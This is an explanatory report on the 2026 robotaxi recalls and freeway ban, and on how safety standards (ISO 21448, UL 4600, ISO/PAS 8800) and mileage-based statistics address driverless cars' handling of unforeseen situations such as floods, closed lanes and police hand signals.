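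On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling the cars "an imminent hazard to public safety". The DMV pointed out that the November incidents had happened despite corrective actions taken after the May incidents. Waymo then stopped its freeway service nationwide. On 19 November it filed two recalls, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. The company attributed the closed-lane incidents to unusual circumstances and said they had caused no collisions or injuries. It was still working on a remedy.

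Reports differ on how many vehicles the November recalls cover. The Machine Record, an online register of incidents, mentions one report of 3,871, the same number as in the federal notice for the June recall, which covered only fifth-generation cars. Rivers gives 4,488 vehicles for each November recall, including both fifth- and sixth-generation systems. The higher number is almost certainly correct, and the lower one was probably carried over from the June notice.

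The other November recall followed a collision on 8 May at an intersection where police were directing traffic. According to the summary of Waymo's filing in AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet*, the car stopped when an officer signalled it to, but passing traffic then blocked its view of the officer. The intersection looked clear, so the car moved forward and collided with a vehicle that came out from behind a large obstruction. Waymo completed a software update for this problem on 6 November, before it filed the recall.

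A controller that reacts only to its current view cannot handle this case. An intersection can look equally clear whether or not an officer has just ordered the car to stop, but the car should wait only if there was an order. The system therefore has to remember the order as part of its state, and something has to determine when the order expires. Waymo had a similar problem with how long its cars waited for school buses. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the cars stopped for buses with flashing lights, then sometimes set off again before the lights went out.

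### Accurate steering on the wrong road

None of these reports describes unstable control, such as a growing oscillation or a car that could not follow its planned path. The notices are short, and only recordings of the planned and actual paths could rule out instability. But the remedies the companies describe all concern perception, planning or the conditions in which the cars may drive, not steering or braking control, so control probably worked.

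| Incident | What the system sensed | What it decided | How the car moved |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flood, 20 April | water that might be too deep | slow down and continue | slowed; probably controlled until the water took it |
| Phoenix ramps, April | did not recognise closure signs | take the closed ramp | probably followed its path |
| Bay Area work zones, 18 May | may not have recognised the zone | enter the lane, perhaps to avoid another hazard | drove between the cones, probably as planned |
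| Smoke, 20 June | probably recognised the smoke too late | enter, then stop and turn away | braked hard and stopped |
| Hand signals, 8 May | the officer, then a blocked view | stop, then go | stopped and moved off, probably as commanded |
| Closed lanes, October and November | not stated | enter and continue | probably followed its path |
| Traffic break, 6 November | not stated | overtake the patrol cars | moved onto the shoulder, probably as planned |

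Let y be the car's sideways position on the road, r the planned position and r* the position it ought to have. Then

|y − r*| ≤ |y − r| + |r − r*|

The term |y − r| is the tracking error, which a stability proof can bound. The term |r − r*| is the planner's error, which that proof does not cover. Suppose the controller keeps the car within 0.1 metres of its planned path, but the planned path follows a closed lane whose centre is 3.6 metres from that of the open one. The car may then be up to 3.7 metres from where it should be, and halving the tracking error only reduces this to 3.65 metres. A Lyapunov function for the tracking error still decreases as it should while the car settles into the closed lane.

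### Known situations, badly handled

A car can also fail in a situation that its designers foresaw, one that is *known but badly handled*. Most of the evidence suggests that these incidents were of this kind.

Waymo had anticipated floods, since its software already had a way to detect floodwater. Zoox describes its update as an improvement to an "existing capability" for detecting smoke. Waymo had also had trouble with closed roads before. The San Francisco Standard's *Waymo, newly unleashed on freeways, causes chaos on 101 ramp* (2024) describes an evening when six Waymo cars got stuck in a coned-off area at a freeway ramp. Before Waymo opened its freeway service to Bay Area passengers in November 2025, Pierre Kreitmann, one of its engineering directors, said at a press event that construction and police activity can be different on freeways (Baron, in *In US first, pioneering robotaxi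 company Waymo will take to freeways*).

In an open letter of 8 July to developers of driverless cars, NHTSA (2026) likewise wrote that emergency scenes are "not rare or extreme 'edge cases'" and called the inability to handle them a "functional insufficiency".

In the companies' defence, the details can be new even when the general situation is familiar, and every scene is new if we describe it finely enough. Designers may have planned for smoke and fire engines but not for a fire scene hidden by smoke and unmarked by cones, or for hand signals but not for an officer who disappears behind passing traffic. The road-vehicle standard ISO 21448 calls such a detail a *triggering condition* when it turns a weakness of the design into hazardous behaviour.

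However, the right behaviour did not depend on those details. A designer could have written rules such as "Do not drive into water of unknown depth" and "stay stopped until the officer releases you" before any of these incidents. The designers failed to foresee that their software would break the rules in these circumstances. They can write a rule for a known situation and test many variations of it, but an unknown situation requires a system that becomes cautious without recognising what is wrong.

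The June recall shows that knowing about a situation doesn't guarantee a fix. Waymo recorded at least 13 incidents in the 38 days from 11 April to 18 May, and 11 in the 40 days from 1 October to 9 November. The remedy may still have helped, because Waymo's fleet had grown and the cars may have passed many more work zones in the autumn. But it clearly did not cover all the ways a car can end up in a closed lane. Similarly, most of the school-bus violations that NHTSA is now investigating happened after Waymo said the remedy for them was in place.

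### What crash comparisons leave out

Waymo's main defence is its overall safety record. According to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (2026), the company claims 95 percent fewer serious crashes and 82 percent fewer injury crashes than human drivers. The Los Angeles Times' *Waymo recalls thousands of its driverless cars* (2026) cites company data from 170 million driverless miles, in which Waymo was 13 times safer than human drivers in crashes involving pedestrians, or about 92 percent fewer such crashes. The newspaper's own analysis of federal data, reported in *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026), found that Waymo's crash rate per million miles is falling, but this does not confirm the company's comparisons with human drivers.

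If these figures are even roughly right, they matter a great deal, because most road deaths happen in ordinary traffic and not in floods or at fire scenes. But an average over all miles contains almost no information about rare situations. Suppose that one mile in 100,000 involves a rare scene, that the robotaxi has 100 times as many serious crashes per mile there as a human driver, and that it has 95 percent fewer everywhere else. Its overall advantage is still 94.9 percent, although firefighters or road workers in those scenes would face much greater danger from it than they do from human drivers. Measuring the crash rate in such scenes directly would take an enormous number of miles.

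Crash rates also omit near misses. None of the 11 closed-lane incidents in the autumn ended in a collision, so the crash count excludes them, although a car at freeway speed among road workers is dangerous. Much of Waymo's mileage comes from city streets, so a good overall record is weak evidence of safety on freeways, where Waymo had offered public rides for only about a year.

Cars that run the same software can make the same mistakes. Seven Waymo cars entered Bay Area work zones on 18 May, and five entered closed freeway sections in Phoenix on 19 April. Human drivers usually err independently, although at the ramp in 2024 some of them followed a Waymo past the cones. Shared software also makes repairs faster, and the June update reached every driverless car in only two weeks. Taking the whole fleet off the freeways is somewhat like switching a monitored aircraft to its backup controller,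 except that Waymo did so only after its cars had entered the closed lanes.

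## ISO 21448 and related rules: how robustness to unknown situations is specified

The cars in the 2026 robotaxi recalls apparently had no broken parts. A car with good brakes and working sensors can still drive into a flood, either because it misjudges the water or because nobody specified what it should do there. ISO 26262, the older safety standard for vehicle electronics, covers only faults, such as a failed chip or a programming error, and assumes that a car is safe if everything works as designed.

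The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) standard *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), usually known as ISO 21448, covers hazards that remain when nothing has failed. It defines safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF) as the "absence of unreasonable risk due to hazards resulting from functional insufficiencies". A *functional insufficiency* is either a gap in the specification or a technical limit, such as a sensor's short range. A risk is unreasonable if it is unacceptable in a given context under society's moral standards.

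ISO 21448 is not intended for functions that engineers already have trusted ways to design and test. ISO's examples include dynamic stability control, which brakes individual wheels to stop a skid. The standard therefore largely excludes the part of a car closest to classical stability theory.

The 2022 edition is still current. A revision began on 14 October 2025, according to *Road vehicles*, a project page of the German standards body DIN. ISO lists the revision as reaching the working-draft stage on 3 July 2026.

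### The four areas

ISO 21448 sorts driving scenarios by whether the designers know about them and whether they lead to hazardous behaviour.

| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Known | Area 1: a shallow puddle that the car crosses safely | Area 2: a flooded underpass that the car is known to misjudge |
| Unknown | Area 4: an untested reflection that the car happens to handle well | Area 3: a kind of flood that nobody has considered and the car drives into |

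The unforeseen situations in this report belong in areas 3 and 4. Most mistakes by the recalled robotaxis probably belong in area 2, because the companies knew about floods, smoke and closed lanes.

According to Reichenbächer, Hipp and Bringmann (2024) in *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data*, the standard requires the company to evaluate the risk in hazardous area 2 explicitly and change the design until the risk is acceptable. For hazardous area 3, the company has to show by statistical testing that the remaining risk is low enough.

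The number of scenarios in an area doesn't measure its risk. Suppose area 3 contains 1,000 scenarios, each of which occurs once in 10 billion km. Together they occur once in 10 million km. A single scenario in area 2 that occurs once in a million km is ten times as frequent as all of them combined. If the harm is equally severe, fixing that one scenario does more good than discovering all 1,000.

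### Standing water, from specification to monitoring

An invented robotaxi company can serve to show the process at work on one condition, standing water. All its numbers are made up.

The company first specifies what the car should do and where. The car's operational design domain (ODD) is city streets with speed limits up to 65 km/h, in any rain, with no more than 10 cm of standing water. The car can easily keep to these streets using a map, but it can respect the water limit only if it can tell how deep the water is.

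The company then identifies the hazards and decides how much risk to accept. Here, the hazard is the car entering deeper water, where it may lose its grip or float, with no driver to correct the mistake. The company sets an *acceptance criterion* of at most one such entry in 100 million km. ISO puts this step before the search for weaknesses, which makes it harder to pick a criterion that the finished car happens to meet.

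Next, the company looks for weaknesses in the design and for the triggering conditions that expose them. *Analysis of Functional Insufficiencies and Triggering Conditions to Improve the SOTIF* (2024) gives the example of a cruise control whose radar has too narrow a field of view for bends. This weakness has no effect on a straight road, but the radar can miss a slower car ahead on a bend.

Standing water exposes two weaknesses in the robotaxi. At 65 km/h, a car that reacts in half a second and brakes at 4 m/s² on a wet road needs about 50 metres to stop. A camera 2 metres above the road sees water at that distance at an angle of just over 2 degrees, so the surface mostly reflects the sky and hides the bottom. The camera therefore cannot see how deep the water is, which is a *performance insufficiency*. The designers programmed the planner to slow down for water but did not specify what it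 should do if the depth is unknown, which is an *insufficiency of specification*. If the planner always stopped in that case, the camera's limit would be harmless. ISO calls insufficiencies *multiple-point* when, like these, they are dangerous only in combination.

Water is usually only part of the triggering condition. *STEAM & MoSAFE* (2023) notes that the triggering condition for a missed object also includes whatever else helps to hide it, such as bad weather. *Triggering Conditions Analysis and Use Case for Validation of ADAS/ADS Functions* (2023) starts by adding one condition at a time to the ODD, so that the cause of each hazard is clear. This is a sensible start, but the dangerous case may be a combination, such as muddy water, darkness and a dip in the road, and 20 conditions form 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three.

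The company now adds the missing rule to the design, so the car stops for any water whose depth it cannot determine. The car can still drive into water that it fails to notice. Suppose it misses 20 percent of deep water in heavy rain and 0.5 percent otherwise, and heavy rain makes up 2 percent of its driving. The average miss rate over all driving is then 0.89 percent. If the fleet meets deep water 100 times in 100 million km, the company might expect its cars to enter it 0.89 times, which is just within its criterion.

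That calculation is wrong because deep water mostly occurs in heavy rain. If 90 of the 100 encounters happen then, the expected number of entries is

90 × 0.2 + 10 × 0.005 = 18.05

which is about 20 times as many. ISO requires companies to take this kind of dependence into account, as Reichenbächer and colleagues point out, if they use the rarity of a scenario to argue that the risk is low.

The company can restrict the car's use as well as improve the car. If it closes flood-prone streets to its cars in heavy rain and so avoids 90 percent of the encounters there, the expected number of entries falls to 1.85. If it also cuts the miss rate in heavy rain from 20 to 10 percent, the expected number falls to 0.95, which meets the criterion.

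Each change can create new hazards, so the changed design goes back to the beginning of the process. For example, a car that stops for every dark patch of tarmac blocks traffic. Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, mention robotaxis that stopped to avoid a crash and got in the way of emergency crews.

To validate the design against known scenarios, the company tests the sensing, the planning, the actuators and the complete car:

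- The sensors face basins of water of measured depth, in rain and at night.
- The planner receives simulated depth estimates, some of them wrong.
- The brakes have to stop the car in the calculated distance on a wet road.
- The complete car passes if it stops before the water is 10 cm deep.

*A Systematic Literature Review on Safety of the Intended Functionality* (2025) describes pass-fail criteria that depend on how the vehicle behaves. A stability proof can help with the actuator test, since it gives a bound on how far the vehicle strays from its commanded path and speed.

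The standard sets no numerical limit for unknown scenarios. According to *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?* (2023), it suggests 16 methods for judging the remaining risk. One is to vary the details of a scenario systematically or at random. The company might vary the colour of the water and the light in simulation and discover that its cameras mistake muddy water for dry concrete. The scenario would then move from area 3 to area 2, and the company could fix the error.

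A simulation varies only the details that someone has included. A burst water main can flood a street on a dry day, when the weather restriction does not apply. A flood can also wash away the road under water that is only 5 cm deep, which is within the depth limit. Test drives might encounter such cases, but only over an enormous number of kilometres.

The 2022 edition of ISO 21448 added a stage in which the company monitors its cars after release. Reichenbächer and colleagues suggest recording unexpected takeovers by the driver. A robotaxi has no driver, so the company would have to record other signs of trouble, such as emergency stops, sudden wheel slip and calls for remote help. If these reveal a new weakness, the company reconsiders the risk. Waymo followed a similar process after the flood in San Antonio, restricting driving at once and then working on a longer-term remedy.

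### Objections to ISO 21448

*On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems* (2023) notes that neither ISO 21448 nor ISO 26262 defines "hazardous behaviour". One company might count only entries into water deep enough to float the car, while another also counts skids in 8 cm of water. The second company would then find it much harder to meet a criterion of one event in 100 million km.

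Koopman and Widen object that ISO 21448 expects companies to write a complete enough specification before they deploy the car, which they doubt is possible on public roads. They also argue that defining an operational design domain (ODD) achieves little unless something enforces it. Suppose a robotaxi waits at a red light while the water around it rises from 5 to 15 cm. It has left its ODD without moving, and it needs an acceptably safe response at short notice. The standard does provide for a fallback response by the driver or the automated system, but in its example of leaving the ODD, the driver responds.

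These are good objections, but ISO 21448 is still an improvement on a standard that assumes the intended design is safe. A company that follows it must at least give an argument about area 3, and regulators and outside experts can challenge that argument.

### What UL 4600 and ISO/PAS 8800 add

UL 4600 is an American standard for autonomous products. Its central requirement is a *safety case*, a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment. UL, the safety organisation that publishes the standard, extended it to cover autonomous lorries in the third edition, issued in 2023.

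For standing water, the main claim might be that flooding causes at most one entry into deep water per 100 million km. Claims about the street closures, the detection of water and the rule to stop would support it, each with its own test results or records. Writing out the argument makes its assumptions easier to see. If the figure of 100 encounters is only a guess from weather records and the true number is 200, the expected number of entries rises from 0.95 to 1.9 and the main claim is false.

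UL 4600 also covers more kinds of loss. In ISO 26262, whose definition of risk ISO 21448 shares, harm means injury to people. UL 4600 includes damage to property and the environment, so the loss of Waymo's empty car in the flood counts even without an injury. Koopman and Widen add that carmakers tend to judge each hazard separately, while UL 4600 strongly recommends adding up the risks. For example, fifty hazards that each cause one accident per 100 million km together cause one per 2 million km.

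However, the company that writes the safety case also has considerable freedom to define "safe" in it. The quality of the safety case depends heavily on who reviews it.

ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, covers learned components in road vehicles. (A PAS, or publicly available specification, is a document that ISO can publish faster than a full standard.) According to *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026), developers first set up a safety argument and requirements for the AI system, then manage the data and develop the model. They derive the requirements partly from the range of inputs the system must handle and from weaknesses discovered in operation.

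The robotaxi's water detector could be required to miss at most 10 percent of deep water in heavy rain. The developers would then need pictures of clear and muddy water at different depths, by day and by night, and a separate set for testing. ISO/PAS 8800 also applies to components that do not perceive the road. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025) uses it with ISO 26262 for a network that estimates a battery's charge, and leaves out ISO 21448 because the system has no complex sensors.

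*Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) criticises ISO/PAS 8800 for assuming that someone has already turned the acceptable risk for the whole vehicle into a target for the learned component. In the flood example, setting that target required estimates of how often deep water occurs, how much of it occurs in heavy rain, and how many encounters the street closures prevent. If any of these estimates is wrong, the 10 percent target may be wrong too, however carefully the developers collect their data.

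### The National Academies' findings

*Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), from the US National Academies, examines the same problem. Its main finding is that machine-learning researchers and safety engineers have different methods, standards and cultures, which they need to reconcile.

Engineers normally write down what a component should do, but the specification of a learned component is effectively its training data. Nobody can collect an example of every possible input, so this specification is always incomplete. The committee adds that nobody can trust a learned model outside the coverage of its training data, and that this coverage is hard to define for images because every image is far from every other.

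The committee also notes that a 5 percent error rate counts as excellent on ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition, while standards for critical subsystems require failure rates below one in a billion. The comparison is loose, because one misread picture need not cause an accident. At a 5 percent error rate, a camera that takes ten pictures a second would produce 1,800 errors an hour. A usable car must make nearly all of them harmless, for example by comparing successive pictures and slowing down when they disagree.

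The National Academies' chapter on engineering, which is largely about learned components, describes roads and many other settings as *open worlds*, where new objects appear even inside the stated operating conditions. A system therefore has to detect novelty and respond cautiously. For example, if it cannot identify an object 100 metres ahead, it should slow down and look again. Engineers should then collect data about the new object and retrain the system, which the committee calls an "outer loop". ISO's monitoring stage has a similar purpose.

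However, a network learns only the features that its task requires, so it can misclassify an object that is new in some other respect as familiar. Testing the novelty detector is also difficult, because engineers who collect examples of a novelty usually want to train on them, after which the examples are no longer novel. The committee concludes that nobody can check the assumptions behind such tests before deployment.

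This makes it hard to follow another of its recommendations, that learned components keep a verified level of accuracy throughout the operating domain. Engineers could verify accuracy only for known kinds of object, and would have to rely on caution for kinds that nobody has seen yet.

The committee pays much less attention to stability. It warns that controllers trained by reinforcement learning may become unstable and cause crashes, but none of the chapter's eight findings concerns this risk.

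### Other meanings of "stable" and "robust"

ISO also writes AI standards jointly with the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), including the ISO/IEC 24029 series on the robustness of neural networks. Part 2, from 2023, covers formal methods such as proofs. Part 3, *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2025), covers statistical methods and is a draft for comment dated 8 December 2025.

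The draft defines stability as the "ability of an AI system to produce invariant output under specified perturbations on input". This suits an image classifier, which should still recognise a stop sign when the picture is slightly noisy. A controller needs nearly the opposite. On the unstable plant x′ = x + u + d from the worked example, a network that always outputs +1 is perfectly stable by this definition, yet the state diverges. The controller u = −3x keeps small deviations under control because its output changes whenever x does.

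BIBO stability also differs from the draft's definition in that it concerns the whole loop, not just the network, and covers every input signal of limited size rather than only the perturbations that someone has specified.

The draft defines robustness as an AI system's ability to maintain its level of performance "under any circumstances". No test could establish this literally, and ISO/IEC call it a general goal that covers several properties. *In-domain robustness* concerns difficult conditions within the intended use, such as background noise for a system that recognises German speech. *Out-of-distribution robustness* concerns conditions outside the intended use, such as Austrian German for the same system. The distribution can also shift without any unusual input. Suppose a speech system understands 95 percent of women's sentences and 85 percent of men's. It scores 90 percent if half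 the sentences come from men, but 87 percent if four-fifths do.

The draft requires developers to state the perturbations the network should withstand and to justify the thresholds it should meet. They can identify perturbations from the intended use, by listing weather and lighting conditions, or from failures in the field, which may reveal perturbations that nobody had listed.

In aviation, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) asks for two kinds of stability in the second version of its guidance on machine learning, issued in 2024. A learning algorithm is stable if small changes to the training data barely change the resulting network, and a trained network is stable if small changes to its input barely change its output. EASA treats behaviour in adverse conditions separately, as robustness. An aircraft whose controller met all these requirements could still develop a growing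 oscillation, because none of them describes how the aircraft responds to the controller.

*Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021), a white paper by French aerospace, rail and car engineers in the DEEL research programme, lists robustness and resilience as separate challenges. It covers only machine-learning methods, neural or not, that learn from labelled examples and finish learning before the system enters service. This excludes most of the controllers in this report, including the pendulum networks trained by reinforcement learning and the adaptive network on NASA's F-15.

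| Term | What has to hold | Under which changes | For which system |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BIBO stability | the output stays limited in size | every input of limited size | the closed loop, or any other system with inputs and outputs |
| Stability, ISO/IEC draft | the output stays the same | specified changes to the input | the AI system |
| Stability of the learning algorithm, EASA | training gives nearly the same network | small changes to the training data | the training procedure |
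| Robustness, ISO/IEC draft | the level of performance stays the same | any circumstances | the AI system |
| SOTIF, ISO 21448 | the risk stays reasonable | known and unknown scenarios | the vehicle |

### Article 15 of the EU AI Act

Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act requires systems classed as high-risk to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life. They must be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its environment. The article mentions backup and fail-safe plans as ways to achieve this, and the run-time assurance of the taxiing aircraft would be one example of such a plan. The article sets no numerical limit and does not define stability.

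The article also uses the term "feedback loops" for systems that keep learning after release and whose biased outputs may become part of their later inputs. This is closer to the drift in an adaptive controller's parameters than to the loop between a controller and a plant, which is what a control engineer means by the term.

An amendment postponed these duties in 2026. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that they will apply from 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses that the Act lists, such as managing critical infrastructure, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

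Article 15 will not apply directly to most cars and aircraft. They already need approval under EU vehicle and aviation laws, and the Act leaves them largely to those laws so that manufacturers don't face two approval systems. However, the European Commission must take the Act's requirements into account when it writes new AI rules under those laws. A robotaxi's maker must therefore mainly follow vehicle approval rules, while Article 15 could apply directly to a learned controller for a city's water supply.

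### Should control theory supply the definitions?

*A New Perspective On AI Safety Through Control Theory Methodologies* (Ullrich, Zimmer and colleagues, 2025) argues that AI safety needs general definitions and that control theory is a good model for them. Researchers now mostly develop separate methods for each kind of AI system, whereas control engineers defined stability and robustness in general terms, then made them precise for particular systems. Learned systems turn inputs into outputs, as control systems do, and control engineers have already extended their concepts once, from continuous signals to digital ones.

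Ullrich and colleagues also point to confusion over the word "stable". In some research on changing data, a model is stable if it keeps working when the data shift, while control engineers apply the word to systems whose state changes over time. Ullrich and colleagues want to distinguish static, non-stationary and dynamic AI systems before defining the properties of each.

Their proposal would have the practical benefit of ruling out phrases like "any circumstances", because a control engineer cannot claim a bound without stating which disturbances it covers. But they acknowledge that concepts like stability need a partly radical reinterpretation, and that most AI systems are exposed to their environment but cannot influence it as a control system does. The second difficulty is smaller for learned controllers, which do act on their surroundings.

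The main objection is that most unforeseen situations have no *signal norm*, an agreed measure of their size. A gust of wind can be measured by its speed, but there is no comparable number for a police officer's raised hand. Counting changed pixels does not help, as the tests of the taxiing aircraft showed, because the hand changes few pixels but reverses what the car should do. Without a measure of input size, "bounded input" has no meaning and no gain can be calculated.

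The objection applies even to standing water, which has a measurable depth. Water 5 cm deep over a washed-out road is a smaller disturbance, measured by depth, than water 10 cm deep over solid tarmac, but it is far more dangerous. Engineers could add the road's condition to the measure, but only after someone had thought of it.

Designers can partly address unforeseen situations by limiting their consequences directly. A car at 20 km/h has a quarter of the kinetic energy it has at 40 km/h, so a lower speed limits the force of an unforeseen collision without requiring any measure of its cause. This bound holds across very different situations, but it does not cover every kind of harm, since a car can also roll slowly into deep water.

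Control theory's practice of stating limits is therefore more useful here than its definition of stability. It would be clearer to reserve "stability" for systems that change over time, such as a closed loop, and to call an unchanged network output "invariance". Companies could then state the range over which a robustness claim holds, wherever such a range exists. No such range exists for a washed-out road or an officer's signal, so companies would still need the kind of risk argument that ISO 21448 and UL 4600 require.

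## The 275-million-mile calculation: how robustness to unknown situations is tested

Checking an acceptance criterion for unknown scenarios takes far longer than writing one. The most direct test is to drive on public roads and count the accidents. Public roads produce situations that nobody has listed, in roughly the proportions in which a car will meet them later. The test is slow because fatal accidents are rare, even with human drivers.

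### Three divided by the mileage

In 2016, Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a report for the American research organisation RAND, calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel to show that they are as safe as people. Let F be the chance of a death in any one mile. If every mile carries the same independent risk, the chance of driving n miles without a death is (1 − F)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5 percent gives

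n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − F) ≈ 3/F

If a fleet of self-driving cars travels n miles without a death, the 95 percent upper confidence limit on its death rate is about 3/n per mile. American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013, so showing with 95 percent confidence that the fleet's rate is no higher takes 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need 12.5 years to cover that distance.

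The 95 percent means that a fleet exactly as dangerous as human drivers would pass the test by luck one time in 20. It is not the probability that a fleet that passes is safer than human drivers.

The 275 million miles are a minimum because they assume that nobody dies. Kalra and Paddock calculate that a fleet would have to drive 8.8 billion miles, with about 96 deaths, to measure a death rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles to within 20 percent. If the cars are 20 percent safer than human drivers, a test would need 5 billion miles to have an even chance of showing it, and 11 billion to have an 80 percent chance. Injuries are much more common than deaths, so 3.9 million miles without one would be enough to show that the cars' injury rate is no higher than that of human drivers.

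*Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) objects that RAND, Mobileye and Volvo based their figures in the billions of miles on the normal distribution, which is inaccurate for small numbers of crashes. The inaccuracy hardly affects the 5-billion-mile figure, since a fleet would have about 43 deaths over that distance. But for cars that are 80 percent safer than human drivers, the same formula gives 78 million miles, which cannot be right because even a perfect record needs 275 million.

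Another dispute is over whether to count deaths or fatal crashes. The blog Driverless Future argues for counting crashes, which raises the requirement to 291 million miles. Crashes fit the formula better because deaths in the same crash are not independent events.

### What 271 million driverless miles show

Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. It drives millions more every week, so it must have passed 275 million soon afterwards. Its cars have been involved in fatal crashes. NHTSA's *Report 30270-9724* describes one in San Francisco in January 2025 that involved a stationary Waymo car. NHTSA's *Report 30270-11713* covers another in Tempe, Arizona, that September, when a Waymo car was slowing for a turn. According to *Data* (2026), a newspaper report on Waymo's record in Phoenix, a motorcyclist ran into the back of the Waymo car and fell, and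 an oncoming car then hit him and drove away.

Neither account suggests that the Waymo car caused the death. A fair comparison still has to include both crashes, because the human rate of 1.09 also includes deaths for which the surviving driver was not at fault.

With a few deaths, the upper limit is the rate at which so few would occur only 5 percent of the time:

| Deaths observed | Upper limit after 271.3 million miles, per 100 million | Miles needed to match 1.09 |
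| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1.10 | 275 million |
| 1 | 1.75 | 435 million |
| 2 | 2.32 | 578 million |
| 3 | 2.86 | 711 million |

If each crash killed one person and there were no other deaths, Waymo's observed rate is 0.74 deaths per 100 million miles, about a third below the human figure. But a fleet as dangerous as human drivers would have two or fewer deaths over this distance 43 percent of the time. Waymo says it has not driven enough for a statistical result on deaths. A third death came after June, in an August crash in Dallas. Another car struck the man first, according to CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026).

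The human benchmark is also a poor match. It covers every kind of road and vehicle in the country, including freeways and motorcycles, while most of Waymo's driving is on city streets. Hubbard (2026) reports in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* that nearly half of the company's miles in California are now driven without a passenger. An empty car has no occupants who could die, so it could crash as often as a human driver and still cause fewer deaths.

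The evidence on serious injuries is much stronger. Waymo's published reduction implies about 3 crashes with a serious injury or death where human drivers would have had about 58, and luck cannot plausibly explain a gap that large. The mileage therefore supports a claim about serious crashes in ordinary city driving, but not yet about deaths.

### New software and new cities

The formula assumes that all the miles test the same car in the same environment, but Waymo changes both. It pools the mileage of all its software versions because splitting the data by version would leave too little for each, and it points out that recent driving makes up most of the total. Pooling is a sensible way to measure the benefit so far, but it provides less evidence about how future versions will perform.

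Suppose the old version causes 0.5 deaths per 100 million miles, and an update has a 1 percent chance of containing a fault that raises this to 50. The expected rate after the update is almost 1, about double the old rate. Restarting the mile count after each update would avoid this problem, but a version that lasts two months at 4 million miles a week covers only about 35 million miles. Even with no deaths in those miles, the upper limit on the death rate would be 8.6 per 100 million miles, eight times the human rate.

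The same car can be riskier in a new city. If a type of icy junction caused one death per 1,000 encounters, it would add 0.01 deaths per 100 million miles in a warm city where a car meets one every 10 million miles. In a cold city where a car meets one every 100,000 miles, it would add 1 death per 100 million miles, almost the entire death rate for human drivers. Waymo notes that the cities in its comparison have no appreciable snowfall.

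Results vary between cities. *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*, a study by IIHS, an institute funded by American car insurers, covers about 50 million driverless miles. Compared with human drivers, Waymo's crash rate was 76 percent lower in Phoenix and 35 percent lower in San Francisco, but 4 percent higher in Austin, where the sample was small. Waymo (2026) counters that in Atlanta its cars had 86 percent fewer injury crashes over 5.4 million miles, despite different roads and traffic.

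Waymo's record in Atlanta is good evidence that its skill at avoiding common crashes carries over to a new place, but almost no evidence about deaths. Even over the 8.6 million miles Waymo had driven there by June, a fleet ten times as deadly as human drivers would have had a 39 percent chance of killing nobody.

### Estimating what nobody has seen

A tester can also ask how often the car still meets something new. The statistician I. J. Good published a method for this in 1953 and credited the idea to Alan Turing. It needs only a list of encounters, sorted into types:

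chance that the next encounter is of a new type ≈ types seen exactly once / all encounters

The estimate can be justified by removing one encounter at random from the record and treating it as the next one. It would look new only if its type occurred exactly once in the record. With 40 such types among 10,000 encounters, the estimate is 0.4 percent, so the car should meet something new about once in 250 encounters.

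The method says something about the unseen without anyone having to imagine it, but the answer depends on what counts as a type. An invented record of 10,000 road encounters shows how much:

| How the tester defines a type | Types seen once | Estimated chance of a new type |
| --- | --- | --- |
| by whether anything blocks the lane | 0 | 0 |
| by what blocks the lane | 40 | 0.4% |
| also by the weather, the light and the road layout | 900 | 9% |
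| by every visible detail | 10,000 | 100% |

Each of the four estimates is correct under its own definition. A company that wants a low figure can get one by using broad categories. A useful definition would group encounters that call for the same response from the car, but a tester cannot always tell in advance which details matter. For example, if a tester records a police officer's raised hand under "pedestrian", the record omits the type of encounter that matters.

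Like the mileage calculation, the Good-Turing estimate assumes that the next encounter comes from the same mixture as the earlier ones, so both fail in a new city.

The record of encounter types also does not measure harm. Suppose 0.4 percent of encounters are new. If one new encounter in a million ends in a death, new encounters cause 4 deaths per billion encounters overall. If one in a hundred does, they cause 40,000. The record of types is identical in both cases. *Engineering Safety in Machine Learning* (Varshney, 2016) defines safety as reducing both the risk and the uncertainty of harmful events, and counts an unwanted outcome as a safety problem only if it is severe enough. A car that fails to recognize a new kind of garden ornament, for example, has met something unfamiliar without putting anyone in danger.

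### Many rare hazards

Philip Koopman, a safety engineer who also wrote the critique of ISO 21448 with Widen, accepts the basic arithmetic. His *Perspective on Waymo's Safety Progress* puts the requirement at about 300 million miles without a death. His deeper objection, from the 2018 paper *The Heavy Tail Safety Ceiling*, is that finding and fixing problems on the road may barely make a car safer if its remaining hazards are numerous and each very rare.

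Two hypothetical cars each meet a dangerous surprise once in 10 million miles. The first car faces 10 kinds of surprise, each occurring once in 100 million miles. The second faces 10,000 kinds, each occurring once in 100 billion miles. After 300 million miles, each car has met about 30 surprises. The engineers then fix each car's response to every kind it has met.

The first car has probably encountered each of its 10 kinds, because the chance of missing any particular kind is 5 percent. The repairs remove about 95 percent of its risk. The second car has encountered about 30 different kinds out of 10,000, so the repairs remove 0.3 percent of its risk. The two cars had the same accident rate before the repairs, and a test that only counted surprises could not have distinguished them.

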